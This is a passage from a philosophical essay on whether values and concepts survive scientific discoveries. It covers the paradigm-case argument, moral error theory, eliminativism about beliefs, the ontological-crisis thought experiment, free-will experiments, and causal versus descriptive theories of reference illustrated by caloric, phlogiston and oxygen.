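It follows that there are free actions. This version doesn't prove that there are miracles, because the corresponding first premise would be that somebody really turned water into wine.

The argument also seems to prove that there were witches. A villager in 1600 could have taught his daughter the word by pointing at an old woman who lived alone and cursed her neighbours, whose cattle then died. Such women existed, and the villagers regarded them as clear examples of witches. The argument fails because the villager pointed at the woman believing that she had powers from the devil, and he was teaching his daughter a word for people with such powers. Watkins made a similar point about spies. Courts have convicted many people of spying, but all of them could conceivably have been innocent, because nobody can see that a person is a spy just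 by looking.

Watkins concluded that the argument faces a dilemma. If the examples merely illustrate a word, they may turn out to lack what the word requires, as the supposed witches did. If they define it, nobody can be wrong about them, but insisting on them is pointless. Suppose "solid" means "of the consistency of such things as desks". Stebbing's claim that desks are solid is then a tautology, and, as Watkins remarked, a tautology can't rebut anyone. This second charge seems too harsh, because only claims about the defining examples become trivial. Whether the ice on a pond is solid is still a question of fact that a skater can get wrong.

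The important difference between "solid" and "witch" is in how people decide when to use them. People find out whether a floor is solid by treading on it, and learning about atoms doesn't change the result. They called a woman a witch because of something they had not observed. Free choice is harder to classify. The bridegroom's friends can see that nobody threatened him, and if that is all "freely" means, what a physicist finds in his brain doesn't matter. But the citizen who wants wrongdoers to suffer uses "freely" to mean that nothing earlier settled the choice. Nobody has observed that about the bridegroom, so pointing to weddings can't establish that people choose freely in this sense.

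The paradigm-case argument therefore can't show what a concept contains, because one has to know that already to tell whether the argument works. It is still useful against alarm that depends on a shift in a word's meaning. According to *Paradigm-Case Argument*, an encyclopedia article, sceptics often make their claims plausible by moving unnoticed between the usual sense of a word and a special one. If "solid" means "without any gaps", then no table is solid, but people don't value solid tables for lacking gaps.

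### What ordinary speakers are committed to

Some metaphysicians hold that there are no statues. They accept that there are atoms arranged "statuewise" but deny that these atoms make up a statue. Korman (2009), in *Eliminativism and the Challenge from Folk Belief*, asks what these metaphysicians should say about everyone else's apparent belief in statues.

One of these metaphysicians, Peter van Inwagen, proposes that people who talk about statues are speaking loosely, as they do when they say that the sun moved behind the elms. If so, ordinary people never held the false belief, and nothing he has discovered contradicts them. Korman replies that people show signs when they are speaking loosely. An educated speaker knows that the sun did not literally move behind the elms. She feels deliberately misunderstood if somebody takes her literally, and she readily agrees that a more careful wording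 is all she meant. Korman finds no such signs when people talk about statues, so he concludes that they mean what they say.

We can look for the same evidence in the cases that matter here. Someone who is told that the floor she called solid is full of tiny gaps will probably answer that she only meant it would hold her. The villager would not have agreed that by "witch" he meant only an unpopular old woman. People may well differ over what they mean by "he chose freely". A registrar at a wedding could accept that she meant only that nobody was forcing the groom, while the citizen would protest that she meant a good deal more. If so, only the citizen has something to rescue, although both use the same words.

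These answers are imperfect evidence, because people may say things under questioning that they did not believe beforehand. Korman himself sets aside what people say under philosophical interrogation for this reason. Someone who says she only ever meant that the floor would hold her might have given up a stronger belief a second earlier. An observer would find it hard to tell such a quick rescue from a case in which nothing needed rescuing.

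Korman also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that ordinary people are badly mistaken. People have some reason for believing in statues, so a philosopher who says there are none has to explain why the belief seems reasonable to them. If she can't, she should worry that whatever misled everyone else has misled her too. Trenton Merricks, another philosopher who denies that there are statues, says that the belief is "nearly as good as true", meaning that there are atoms arranged statuewise. Korman answers that this doesn't explain the belief, since it would be irrational to infer a statue from such atoms unless one already thought that there were statues. He concludes only that those who deny statues still have to explain why people believe in them, not that statues exist.

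Korman's challenge is much less threatening to someone who denies that there are witches or uncaused choices, because it is easy to explain how reasonable people might have come to believe in them. Villagers who believed in witches had dead cattle and, quite often, confessions obtained by torture. A person making a choice is unaware of most of what is going on in her brain, so she could easily suppose that nothing there determines what she chooses. The challenge therefore does most to defend belief in tables and statues, and hardly anyone has lost a value by giving up that belief.

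### Keeping the old model

A discovery might also leave people's values unchanged because they never apply it to those values. Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on LessWrong, starts with a robot built to collect loose change around its owner's house. Its utility function is defined over the everyday objects in its model of the world. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function takes objects with shapes and colours as input, so it returns an error when it receives particles, and the robot crashes.

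Humans learn the same physics without crashing. Wei Dai attributes this to their everyday model, which divides the world into themselves, other people and "Dumb Matter", and treats all three as basic. In this model, a pain is something like a label attached to a person, and being selfish just means treating the object labelled "self" differently from the rest. People's values are about these labelled objects. When people learn physics, they keep the model and the values, and add rules for consulting the physics in limited circumstances. For example, an engineer may use equations to work out whether a bridge will hold and then go back to thinking of the people on it as people.

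Wei Dai calls this "rather clever" because people get the benefit of physics without having to decide which movements of particles constitute a pain, or which ones constitute themselves. In the earlier notation, they keep U(T) and use physics to predict T better, without having to write down g, the link from particles to T. This saves little effort for temperature, since physicists know g for a gas, but a great deal for pain, because nobody knows g there.

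Wei Dai disagrees with Stebbing's view that the ordinary picture needs no repair. He thinks people leave it unrepaired because they can mostly get by with it, and he doubts that they always will. The everyday model assumes one mind to a body, but he imagines a future in which people have unusual mental architectures, run as vast numbers of copies on different kinds of hardware, or merge into groups with no clear boundaries. Anyone who wanted to be selfish, or to prevent pain, would then have to decide what counts as oneself or as pain. A reader commented that he saw no crisis and asked for a concrete example of trouble. The example he got in reply was the question of when a fetus or an animal can feel pain, which arises without any future technology.

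Another commenter proposed a shortcut that combines two processes. The world determines a person's everyday model, and the model determines her value judgements, so together they produce a judgement about the world itself. This supplies a g, but one that includes all the person's mistakes, so an illusion of happy friends would be valued as highly as friends who really are happy.

Wei Dai sees no guarantee that the full translation, if people had to make it, would "add up to moral normality". Evolution assembled the everyday model piecemeal, so there may be no way to map it onto physics that is principled enough for people who dislike arbitrariness in morals. If there isn't one, their despair would be legitimate, though he concedes that one could call it premature. A commenter worried instead that there would be far too many acceptable translations. Either outcome would count against the view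 that nothing needs rescuing, at least for pain and the self.

Wei Dai is less worried about loss of faith. He says that a model containing gods, oneself, other people and matter changes very little when the number of gods turns out to be zero. Values may change more than the model does. One commenter described a person who puts avoiding God's displeasure ahead of everything else. If she stops believing in God, all the considerations she used to ignore now decide what she does. A small change in what someone thinks exists can therefore overturn most of her choices, while the enormous change from believing in solid matter to believing in atoms doesn't affect which table she chooses.

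### Weakening the belief in free will

Whether people's attitudes depend on a metaphysical belief is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have tried to answer it for free will. Undermining people's belief in free will should make them less punitive if that belief is why they want wrongdoers punished, and should make no difference if their attitudes never depended on it.

In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler (2008) had 30 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read that free will is an illusion, and the others read a passage that did not discuss it. The students then did mental arithmetic on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar. Those who read the attack on free will let the answer appear more often. In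 a second experiment with 122 participants, people who had read deterministic statements overpaid themselves for their test scores.

Azim Shariff and colleagues (2014), in *Free Will and Punishment*, came closer to measuring the citizen's attitude. They too used Crick's passage, then asked participants to sentence a man who had beaten someone to death. The case description ruled out any need to reform him or deter others, so a longer sentence could serve only as retribution. Participants who had read Crick's attack on free will recommended about five years in prison, and the others about ten.

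Other laboratories have had trouble reproducing the cheating result. Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues (2020) repeated the first experiment with 621 participants, some of whom read a clearer version of the argument against free will. They found no difference in cheating, and the passages did not measurably change what people believed about free will. Oliver Genschow and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, pooled 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. On average, the manipulations lowered belief in free will by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. After correcting for small samples and journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found little evidence that the manipulations also affected attitudes or behaviour.

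The manipulations barely changed people's belief in free will, so the results don't establish that the attitudes are independent of it. Even if the wish to punish followed the belief exactly, it would have shifted by only about 0.29 standard deviations. An experimenter would need nearly 190 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size, and about 750 if the wish to punish followed the belief only half as closely. The pooled results are evidence against the large effects that the early experiments reported, but they are compatible with a modest dependence, and they can't show what would happen to someone who really stopped believing in free will.

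A strong effect would not have settled the matter either. Readers of Crick might punish less because the passage left them gloomy or made criminals seem ill, not because their idea of desert requires uncaused choices. Reading one scientist's opinion for a few minutes is also very different from living with a settled discovery. A reader can disbelieve the passage, or accept it and never use it when she thinks about crime, much as Wei Dai's humans accept particle physics. Shariff and colleagues found that students became less retributive after a longer exposure, a university course in neuroscience, but those students had chosen the course. A society in which everyone had known for generations that choices have earlier causes might punish much as ours does or very differently, and no experiment so far comes close to showing which.

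## The case for giving the concept up

Defenders of abandonment can agree that many concepts survive a scientific discovery, as solidity survived the discovery that floors are mostly empty space. They can still hold that some concepts contain a *non-negotiable commitment*, a belief so central that nothing falls under the concept unless it has the feature the belief describes. If nothing has that feature, nothing falls under the concept, including close substitutes.

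Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, illustrates the idea with tapu, a kind of forbiddenness that European explorers came across in the South Pacific. The islanders thought of tapu as a pollution that could lie in objects, pass to people by contact and disappear after certain rituals, usually involving washing. An explorer therefore couldn't translate "tapu" as "morally forbidden" and suppose that the islanders merely had different opinions about morality. He would naturally conclude that nothing is tapu, because no such pollution exists. Joyce points out that the explorer could conclude this and still think that the concept serves the islanders well.

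Infection is surprisingly similar to tapu, since microbes also live on objects, spread by contact and wash off. But an islander who learned about microbes would be unlikely to conclude that tapu had been infection. A chief's belongings could be tapu without carrying any disease, and microbes don't make it a violation to touch something. She might keep washing her hands, but for a new reason. Defenders of abandonment think nothing real fits some of our own concepts any better than infection fits tapu. Joyce's main example is morality.

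Prinzing, in *Metaethical Revisionism*, a thesis written against Joyce's conclusion, separates three premises in the argument:

1. Moral judgements presuppose reasons that apply to people whatever they want or care about.
2. No such reasons exist.
3. The presupposition is non-negotiable, so judgements without it would not be moral judgements.

It follows that no act is right or wrong. This is a *moral error theory*, the view that moral judgement as a whole presupposes something that doesn't exist. Philosophers have mostly argued over the first two premises, but Prinzing finds the third the most interesting. It is also the premise that rules out a rescue, because someone who accepts only the first two can reply that people have misunderstood rightness, as they once misunderstood heat.

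### Rules that nobody made

The first two premises come from Mackie's *Ethics* (1977). Mackie thought that to call something good is to say that it satisfies the requirements in question. A good car satisfies the requirements of drivers, and a good chess move satisfies those of someone trying to win. People supply these requirements, but Mackie thought that a person making a moral judgement refers to requirements that nobody imposed. He called them *objectively prescriptive*. They are objective because they exist independently of anyone's valuing or choosing, and prescriptive because they give people reasons to act. The moral philosopher Hare notes that Mackie attributed belief in such requirements to ordinary people as well as to misguided philosophers.

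Mackie denied that there are objective moral requirements. According to his *argument from queerness*, they would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe, and it is hard to see how anyone could detect them. He also thought that moral disagreement is too widespread for people to be detecting such requirements, and that people more probably mistake their own feelings about an act for a feature of the act. Strangeness alone proves little, since physicists have accepted some very strange things because of what they explained. But if Mackie is right about our feelings, objective requirements explain nothing about our moral opinions.

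Hare thought the question of whether values are objective was empty. He imagined one world that contains objective values and another that has lost them, with people in both caring about exactly the same things, and could see no difference between the two. Mackie answered that only in the first world does something back up and validate what people care about. Those who would give the concept up worry about losing this support. Suppose a woman keeps a promise at great cost because she thinks she must, whatever she would prefer. If she learns that the "must" came only from her own feelings and her neighbours' expectations, she can still keep the promise, but what she took to be a reason to override her preferences was partly another preference.

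Joyce argues that a "morality" without this authority would be a change of subject. In an example that Prinzing retells, Joyce imagines Celadus, a man kidnapped and forced to fight as a gladiator. The rules of combat forbid throwing sand in an opponent's eyes, but doing so is his only hope of survival. The rules apply to Celadus but give him no real reason to obey. Gyges, in Plato's story, can make himself invisible and kills for gain. Joyce thinks we would refuse to say that Gyges, too, is merely breaking rules he has no reason to follow. If we could say this about a code, Joyce would deny that it was morality, even if it forbade exactly the acts that morality forbids. Philosophers in this debate call such a code "schmorality".

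According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Joyce defends the second premise over three chapters, arguing that all reasons for action depend on the agent's desires and interests. If he is right, Gyges has no reason to spare his victims unless killing them would damage something Gyges cares about. In a later book, Joyce adds that moral facts would require moral responsibility, which he thinks nobody has. If this argument works, the citizen who stopped believing in free choice would have to give up right and wrong as well as desert. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, finds the argument unpersuasive.

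Many moral realists agree with Joyce that moral reasons are inescapable but, unlike him, think such reasons exist. As Joyce observes, an error theorist can use their arguments for the first premise against critics who reject it. Stephen Finlay is one of those critics. In *The Error in the Error Theory*, he accepts that nothing has absolute authority but denies that moral judgements presuppose it. He adds that even if speakers did assume such authority, their assumption wouldn't affect what makes a moral claim true.

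A concept can survive losing a feature that people thought it had, as simultaneity did. Before Einstein, people assumed that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is measuring. That assumption was wrong, but people were still often right when they said that two guests had arrived at the same time. Anyone who argues for giving up the concept of morality has to show that morality can't lose its authority as harmlessly as simultaneity lost its absoluteness.

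### Which beliefs are non-negotiable?

Joyce uses translation to test whether a claim is non-negotiable for a concept. Georg Stahl and other chemists held that bodies store phlogiston, that they release it when they burn, and that soot is almost pure phlogiston. A foreign people might have a word, "schmogiston", that has a similar place in their account of burning, but deny one of these claims. If that denial alone would stop us translating the word as "phlogiston", the claim is non-negotiable. Perhaps no single claim is. We might accept the translation if the foreigners rejected any two of the three claims, but not all three. Joyce therefore doesn't require a candidate to match everything people believed.

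He connects the test with what people do when they discover a mistake. They may drop one belief and keep using the word much as before, or they may stop using it to describe the world. When Lavoisier introduced oxygen, a follower of Stahl couldn't claim that oxygen was what he had always called phlogiston and that he had only been wrong about its being stored and released. Oxygen combines with a burning body instead of escaping from it, so nearly the whole phlogiston account was backwards.

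But people are poor at predicting which discoveries would make them give up a word. A chemist in 1890 might well have said that nothing divisible could be an atom, since the word comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Physicists later split atoms and kept the word. Prinzing lists atoms, mass and marriage among the things people have come to understand differently without changing the subject. By contrast, he thinks that anyone who used "God" for something other than an all-powerful creator would be changing the subject. He also warns that people's first answers about their own concepts can mislead. Someone may say that birds are feathered animals that fly, then correct herself when she remembers penguins.

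Speakers also disagree with one another. Joyce appeals to what "we" would say about Gyges, but Philippa Foot once put moral standards on a par with those of etiquette, and Bernard Williams doubted that ordinary people want moral obligation to bind everyone regardless of their desires. Joyce can settle such disagreements about phlogiston by consulting the chemists, because ordinary speakers deferred to them, but there are no moral experts to whom everyone defers. Prinzing thinks that only empirical research could show whether ordinary moral thought presupposes inescapable reasons, and he found almost no such research.

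Joyce admits that his test isn't a procedure for deciding cases, which is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know what to value. Even if she ignores other speakers and asks only whether she herself would keep the word after learning the truth, she may already know the truth and still be undecided. The test then gives no result until she decides.

### Was Mackie an abandoner?

Mackie, who named error theory, denied that there are objective values but spent much of the same book defending moral principles. Gilbert Harman compared this to proving that God doesn't exist and then considering whether He is wise and loving. Several recent writers think the inconsistency comes from the usual interpretation of Mackie, not from Mackie himself.

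Berker (2019) argues in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie never denied that there are moral values. By Berker's count, Mackie states his main thesis forty-six times as the claim that there are no objective values and fourteen times as the claim that there are no objective moral values, but never as the claim that there are no moral values. In a late book, Mackie called his view "an adequate reply to nihilism about value". On Berker's reading, people wrongly assume that moral values are objective, but their moral judgements can still be true. Similarly, it can be true that a shovel is red even if people are wrong to assume that colours are in objects just as they appear.

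There is strong evidence that Mackie wanted to keep moral judgement in some form. After denying that there are objective values, he went on making moral judgements for several chapters, and he referred back to that denial as he did so. But he also called himself a moral sceptic, which Berker concedes counts slightly against this reading, and he raised the possibility that all affirmative moral judgements are false and never explicitly rejected it.

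Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, develops Victor Moberger's reading of Mackie as a "conceptual pruner". Ridge explains pruning with the word "lucky". Some people use it to mean that a gambler has a power that makes winning tomorrow likely, which nobody has. Others mean only that the gambler won more than anyone could have expected. We can drop the first use and keep the second without inventing a new meaning. Ridge thinks Mackie wanted to do the same with moral words. If "good" means satisfying whatever requirements are in question, speakers can already use it for the requirements of a social institution without claiming that those requirements are part of the nature of things.

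Kalf (2018), in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, thinks Mackie proposed a bigger change. According to Kalf, Mackie held that ordinary moral concepts refer to nothing, and that we should redefine them to require only prescriptions that depend on human attitudes. The reason is practical, since people want the benefits of cooperation but their sympathies are too limited to secure them. Kalf and Ridge both cite a 1976 footnote in which Mackie called for "conceptual reform" in ethics and said he hoped to discuss it in another book.

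Joyce reads Mackie as recommending that people treat morality as a useful fiction. But Berker and Ridge point out that in the passage Joyce relies on, Mackie described only the objectification of moral values as a fiction. In *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, Lossau gives a more cautious interpretation, that Mackie never fully endorsed the claim that moral statements are untrue and didn't need to take a position on it.

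If Berker, Ridge or Kalf is right, Mackie, the best-known abandoner, kept most of what Joyce would give up, though that alone doesn't make him a rescuer in Yudkowsky's sense. On Berker's reading, Mackie corrects one belief about moral values but keeps the values, much as Stebbing still called the floor solid. On Ridge's reading, he keeps an innocent sense that moral words already had. Kalf's reading comes closest to abandonment, because Mackie gives up the old concept and chooses a new one for its usefulness, without claiming that the old one was tracking the new rules all along. Mackie doesn't accept Joyce's third premise on any of these readings, so the premise has to rest on Joyce's arguments rather than on Mackie's reputation.

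### Beliefs and desires

Paul Churchland's argument that people may one day discard the concepts of belief and desire doesn't depend on claims about morality. He treated everyday psychology as a theory with its own laws, such as that someone who fears an outcome wants it not to happen. Beliefs and desires are posits of this theory, as phlogiston was of Stahl's. In his 1981 paper, Churchland gave three reasons for expecting the theory to fail. It explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory or learning, or about how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. It has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and over a longer period its scope has shrunk, because people once explained the behavior of storms and rivers by their moods too. Finally, physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together, but everyday psychology doesn't fit with them.

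The first two reasons are weaker than they look. An explanation of why somebody bought an umbrella needn't also explain sleep, and a theory might stay the same for centuries because it works. For example, two friends who agree to meet at a station on Tuesday can each predict where the other will be, which no neuroscientist could do from a brain scan. The lack of fit with neuroscience is a better reason for doubt, but it is hard to know what it shows while neuroscience is unfinished.

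Even if Churchland is right that the theory is poor, a poor theory can be about something real. Some ancient healers thought that epilepsy was a punishment from the gods. They were wrong about nearly everything to do with the illness, but it was real. Others explained the same convulsions by saying that a demon had entered the patient, and in their case the thing they described didn't exist. So a theory's being bad can't by itself show that its object doesn't exist. William Lycan defended belief in this way. He was willing to give up much of common opinion about beliefs without concluding that nobody has any.

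Churchland therefore needs something like Joyce's third premise. He might say, for instance, that a belief must have content that a sentence could express, and must cause the believer to act because of that content. If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that met both conditions, he would have a strong case against beliefs. His three reasons make such a finding somewhat more likely, but they don't show that neuroscientists have made it, or that people would refuse to call something a belief if it didn't meet both conditions.

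### Never having to admit a mistake

Abandoners also object more generally that nearly every discredited concept has some nearest successor, so a person who moves her values onto successors by default may never have to admit that she valued something unreal. Churchland made a similar complaint about philosophers who protect beliefs and desires by defining them through their effects. Alchemists explained the properties of metals by the spirits in them. An alchemist could have said that to contain the spirit of mercury is simply to be disposed to shine, to melt when heated, and so on. Since some metals do shine and melt, no discovery could then show that the spirits were unreal. Churchland constructed the same kind of defence for phlogiston.

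Kalf's example of conceptual reform shows how a rescue could go wrong. We could decide that from tomorrow "witch" will mean a woman who wears black clothes and whom society marginalises, and then there would be witches. Kalf presents this as a new meaning and doesn't suggest that anyone should feel about these women as villagers once felt about witches. But if villagers kept their hatred along with the word, they would hate outcasts for being outcasts. Villagers had usually applied the old concept to such women, so a careless rescuer might well say that it had referred to them all along.

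Yudkowsky has two answers. First, his default covers cases in which X turns out to be composed of Y, and a witch's powers aren't composed of poverty and black clothes. Second, he can go back to the value that came before the false belief. The villager first feared for her cattle and children, then came to believe in the devil's helpers and hated them as a result. She can admit that the belief was false, give up the hatred and attach her original fear to cattle disease. The former believer who stops equating goodness with God's commands does much the same. Both admit a mistake, so people who rescue a value do sometimes have to admit they were wrong.

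However, rewinding only removes mistakes that people added to an earlier feeling. When the citizen drops her theory that choices have no causes, she returns to a bare wish that the wrongdoer should suffer. Yudkowsky would have her keep that wish unless she finds a separate reason against it. An abandoner may suspect that the real problem is the wish itself, which already includes the thought that the man deserves to suffer no matter what caused him to act. If so, she has no earlier feeling free of the mistake to recover. Joyce's argument has the same form, since he finds the false commitment in ordinary moral thought rather than in a theory added later.

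Abandoners risk the opposite error. By calling every false belief non-negotiable, they could have talked chemists out of believing in atoms. To guard against both errors, a person can say beforehand what discovery would make her give a value up. Someone who values warmth can do this easily. He might stop valuing it if hot baths and sunny days turned out to have nothing in common except his opinion of them. If the citizen can't think of any finding about human choice that would make her stop wanting wrongdoers to suffer, the abandoner has good reason to distrust her rescue. She may answer that her wish never depended on any such finding, but then she can't justify it by saying that wrongdoers chose freely.

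## How a word can keep its reference when the theory changes

The careless rescuer who says that "witch" referred to outcasts all along makes a claim about *reference*, the relation between a word and the things it is about. Joyce's explorer makes one too when he concludes that "tapu" never referred to anything. To judge such claims, we need to know what makes a word refer to one thing rather than another, or to nothing. Philosophers have given two main answers, which often lead to different conclusions about discredited concepts.

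### Two accounts of reference

On the *description theory*, a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs associated with it. To find out what a scientific term refers to, one collects what the theory's supporters believe about the thing and looks for something that fits most of those beliefs. If nothing does, the term refers to nothing. David Lewis gave the idea its standard formal statement in 1970. Two predictions by the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier illustrate the two outcomes. In 1846 he calculated where an unseen planet must be to disturb the orbit of Uranus, and an observer in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. In 1859 he proposed another planet near the sun, called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nothing fits that description, and Einstein later explained the oddity without a planet.

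The description theory has a problem when scientists change their minds. If "electron" refers to whatever fits everything a physicist believes about electrons, then a physicist who revises her theory is no longer talking about the same thing, and two physicists who seem to disagree about electrons are talking about different things. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, recalls that in the 1960s and 1970s this worry made many philosophers doubt whether anyone could choose rationally between theories. Requiring only most of the beliefs to be true eases the problem, but then somebody has to say which ones matter.

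According to Papineau, philosophers never solved the problem but forgot about it once the *causal theory* of reference appeared in the 1970s. Saul Kripke and Keith Donnellan devised the theory for proper names, and Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended it to words for kinds of thing, such as "water" and "tiger". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), a name refers to whatever has the right causal link to it, and speakers need not be able to describe that thing correctly. Someone first introduces the word in the presence of a thing, or of a sample of a kind, and other people pick up the word and pass it on. Later speakers still refer to that thing or kind, however wrong their beliefs about it are, so people who thought that whales were fish were still talking about whales.

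Kripke used heat as an example. People identified heat by how it feels, so "heat" referred to whatever in hot things produces that feeling. Physicists later discovered that this was the motion of molecules. If Kripke is right, the warmth-lover was fond of molecular motion before anyone had heard of molecules, which is very close to what Yudkowsky wants the warmth-lover to conclude.

The description theory makes it easy to eliminate things, and the causal theory makes it easy for them to survive. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, illustrate this with the dispute about beliefs and desires. To get from the failure of everyday psychology to the conclusion that there are no beliefs, eliminativists assume that the central terms of a badly false theory refer to nothing, and that step needs the description theory. Lycan, who thinks that beliefs could survive the failure, leans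 towards Putnam's account. He expects "belief" to turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if the state has few of the properties people ascribe to beliefs. Lycan and an eliminativist could therefore agree about everything neuroscientists find and still disagree about whether beliefs exist. (Bishop and Stich reject both arguments, because neither side shows that the relation it favours really is reference.)

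The same choice between theories arises for the citizen who wants wrongdoers to suffer. If the most important part of her description of a free choice is that nothing earlier settled it, the description theory probably implies that there are no free choices. But perhaps she learned the phrase "free choice" from examples, such as bridegrooms and shoppers. On the causal theory, it would then refer to whatever kind of process occurs when such people choose, and free choices would exist even though she was wrong about how they work.

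### Heat without caloric

The history of heat is a good test of the two accounts, because scientists kept one of its main words and dropped another. In the 1760s Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist, applied heat to melting ice and found that neither the ice nor the water got warmer. Melting a kilogram of ice takes about 334 kilojoules, enough to heat the resulting water from 0 °C to nearly 80 °C. Black called this heat *latent*, or hidden, because the water gives it back when it freezes. His result showed that the amount of heat in a body is not the same thing as its temperature.

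Antoine Lavoisier, the chemist who overthrew phlogiston, also proposed a theory of heat. He and his colleagues coined the word *calorique* in 1787 for the cause of heat. *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat* (Votsis and Schurz, 2012) describes caloric as an elastic fluid of weightless particles that repelled one another but were drawn to ordinary matter. Its total amount never changed. A body that took in caloric usually became hotter, and it expanded because the particles pushed each other apart. In melting ice, caloric combined with the particles of water and could no longer affect a thermometer. The theory also explained why gases are springy and why a hot body and a cold one in contact end up equally warm.

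In 1798 Count Rumford, who supervised the arsenal at Munich, reported an experiment in which horses turned a blunt borer inside a cannon surrounded by water. The water boiled after two and a half hours without any fire. Supporters of caloric could say that friction squeezed the fluid out of the metal, but then the metal should eventually have run out of it, and Rumford found no sign that it did. He concluded that heat was a kind of motion. He persuaded few people because, as Votsis and Schurz point out, nobody had yet developed the rival theory far enough to compete.

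James Joule's measurements in the 1840s were stronger evidence against the idea that heat is a fluid. He let falling weights turn a paddle in an insulated vessel of water, and after twenty falls the water was about half a degree Fahrenheit warmer. By 1850 he had calculated that warming a pound of water by one degree takes the work done by a 772-pound weight falling one foot (the modern figure is about 778). He got nearly the same figure when he stirred mercury or rubbed iron against iron. If a fixed amount of work always produces a fixed amount of heat, then heat can't be a fluid whose total never changes. Instead, heat is one form of energy, and energy is conserved. Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell then worked out the kinetic theory of gases, in which temperature depends on the average energy of the molecules' motion.

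Modern physicists divide the old notion of heat among temperature, heat in the strict sense of energy in transfer, Q, and *internal energy*, U, which is all the energy that a body's molecules have, including the potential energy stored in the forces between them. If W is the work done on a body, its internal energy changes by

ΔU = Q + W

A kettle warms water by adding heat (Q), whereas Joule's paddle warmed it by doing work (W), with no Q. The water can end up in exactly the same state either way, so the question of how much heat it contains has no answer. In Black's experiment, Q went into the ice and its internal energy (U) rose, but its temperature stayed the same because the energy loosened the bonds between molecules.

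The word "heat" survived even though its modern technical meaning is quite far from what Black meant by it. The word was much older than any theory of heat, and people had learned it from fires and hot food. Most of what they believed about heat was still true after Joule: fires give it out, it melts ice, and it passes from hot things to cold ones. The word therefore kept its reference on the description theory, because enough of the description fits, and on the causal theory, because it had been attached to real instances for centuries.

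"Caloric" had no such independent use. Lavoisier had coined it for a hypothetical cause, and most of his theory concerned the properties of a fluid that doesn't exist. On the description theory, the word therefore referred to nothing. The causal theory seems to give a different result. If Lavoisier introduced "caloric" for whatever makes bodies hot and pushes their particles apart, he had named the energy of molecular motion without knowing it. Most people would find that strange, but Lavoisier came close to saying it in his 1789 textbook. He remarked that we needn't strictly suppose that caloric is a real substance, since it is enough to think of it as the repulsive cause, whatever that may be, that separates the particles of matter.

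### The trouble with pointing

Papineau objects that the causal theory supplies referents for words that plainly have none. It threatens to make "phlogiston" refer to air that has lost its oxygen to burning, and "spirit possession" to psychological disturbance. By the same reasoning, "witch" refers to friendless old women, since they were the people villagers pointed at. The theory implies that people almost never value or hate something unreal, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she has done so.

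It isn't even clear that "phlogiston" would refer to the gas Papineau mentions. If Stahl's followers introduced the word for whatever causes burning, it referred to oxygen. Several chemists in the 1780s thought phlogiston was the inflammable gas we call hydrogen. All three gases had some causal connection with the experiments in which chemists used the word.

The difficulty is general because any sample belongs to many kinds at once. Someone who points at a tiger also points at a mammal and a striped thing, and pointing doesn't show which she means to name. Kripke's account of "heat" has the same problem. In a sauna, a nail in the bench can burn someone sitting comfortably on the wood around it, even though the nail and the wood are equally hot, because the nail passes energy into the skin faster. If people named whatever produces the feeling of heat, they may have named the rate at which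 energy enters the skin instead of molecular motion. The causal theorist can reply that they meant the property of hot *things* that produces the feeling. That is reasonable, but it relies on a description, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

Papineau's other objection concerns things that scientists name before they detect them, such as neutrinos and quarks. (He also mentions the positron, which is a poorer example because Carl Anderson photographed its track in 1932, before anyone had named it.) In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle was carrying off the energy that seemed to go missing when certain nuclei decayed. Nobody detected the neutrino until 1956, so Pauli could not point to one.

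A causal theorist might answer that Pauli pointed to the neutrino's effects and named whatever caused them. But Niels Bohr suspected at the time that energy wasn't conserved in these decays. If he had been right, physicists would have said that there were no neutrinos, rather than that "neutrino" referred to a failure of energy conservation. So physicists must have been using the word for a particle that carries energy away, and because of that description, the word could have referred to nothing.

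Even Putnam used descriptions to separate terms that refer from terms that don't. Laudan (1981) reports in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that Putnam counted Dalton's "atom", Mendel's "gene" and Bohr's "electron" as referring because real things approximately fit what those scientists believed, and "phlogiston" and "ether" as failing to refer. That test is much closer to the description theory than to the pure causal theory.

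### What Priestley breathed

If neither theory is right about every word, perhaps different uses of a word get their reference in different ways. Philip Kitcher developed this idea, and his main example is the English chemist Joseph Priestley. In 1774 Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which candles burned more vigorously than usual. A mouse lived in it for half an hour, about twice as long as he would have expected in the same amount of ordinary air. Like Stahl, Priestley believed in phlogiston, and he thought that a flame goes out when the air can hold no more of it. He reasoned that this gas, which we call oxygen, must have had its phlogiston removed, so he called it "dephlogisticated air".

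In the version that Bishop and Stich quote, Kitcher distinguishes three ways an utterance can refer. The speaker may intend to pick out whatever fits a description, she may intend to pick out something in front of her, or she may mean what other people mean. In the third case, the reference goes back through those people to an earlier use of one of the first two kinds. Priestley sometimes used "dephlogisticated air" for what remains when a substance supposedly given off in burning is removed from the air. He then referred to nothing, because burning gives off no such substance. But when he used it for the gas that he and his mice had breathed, he referred to oxygen, so many of his remarks about the gas were true, including that things burn better in it than in ordinary air.

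Kitcher (1982) uses the term *reference potential* for the range of ways a community's uses of a word can get their reference. A concept changes when this range changes. For example, later chemists stopped picking out oxygen by its lack of phlogiston but still picked it out by producing it in the laboratory.

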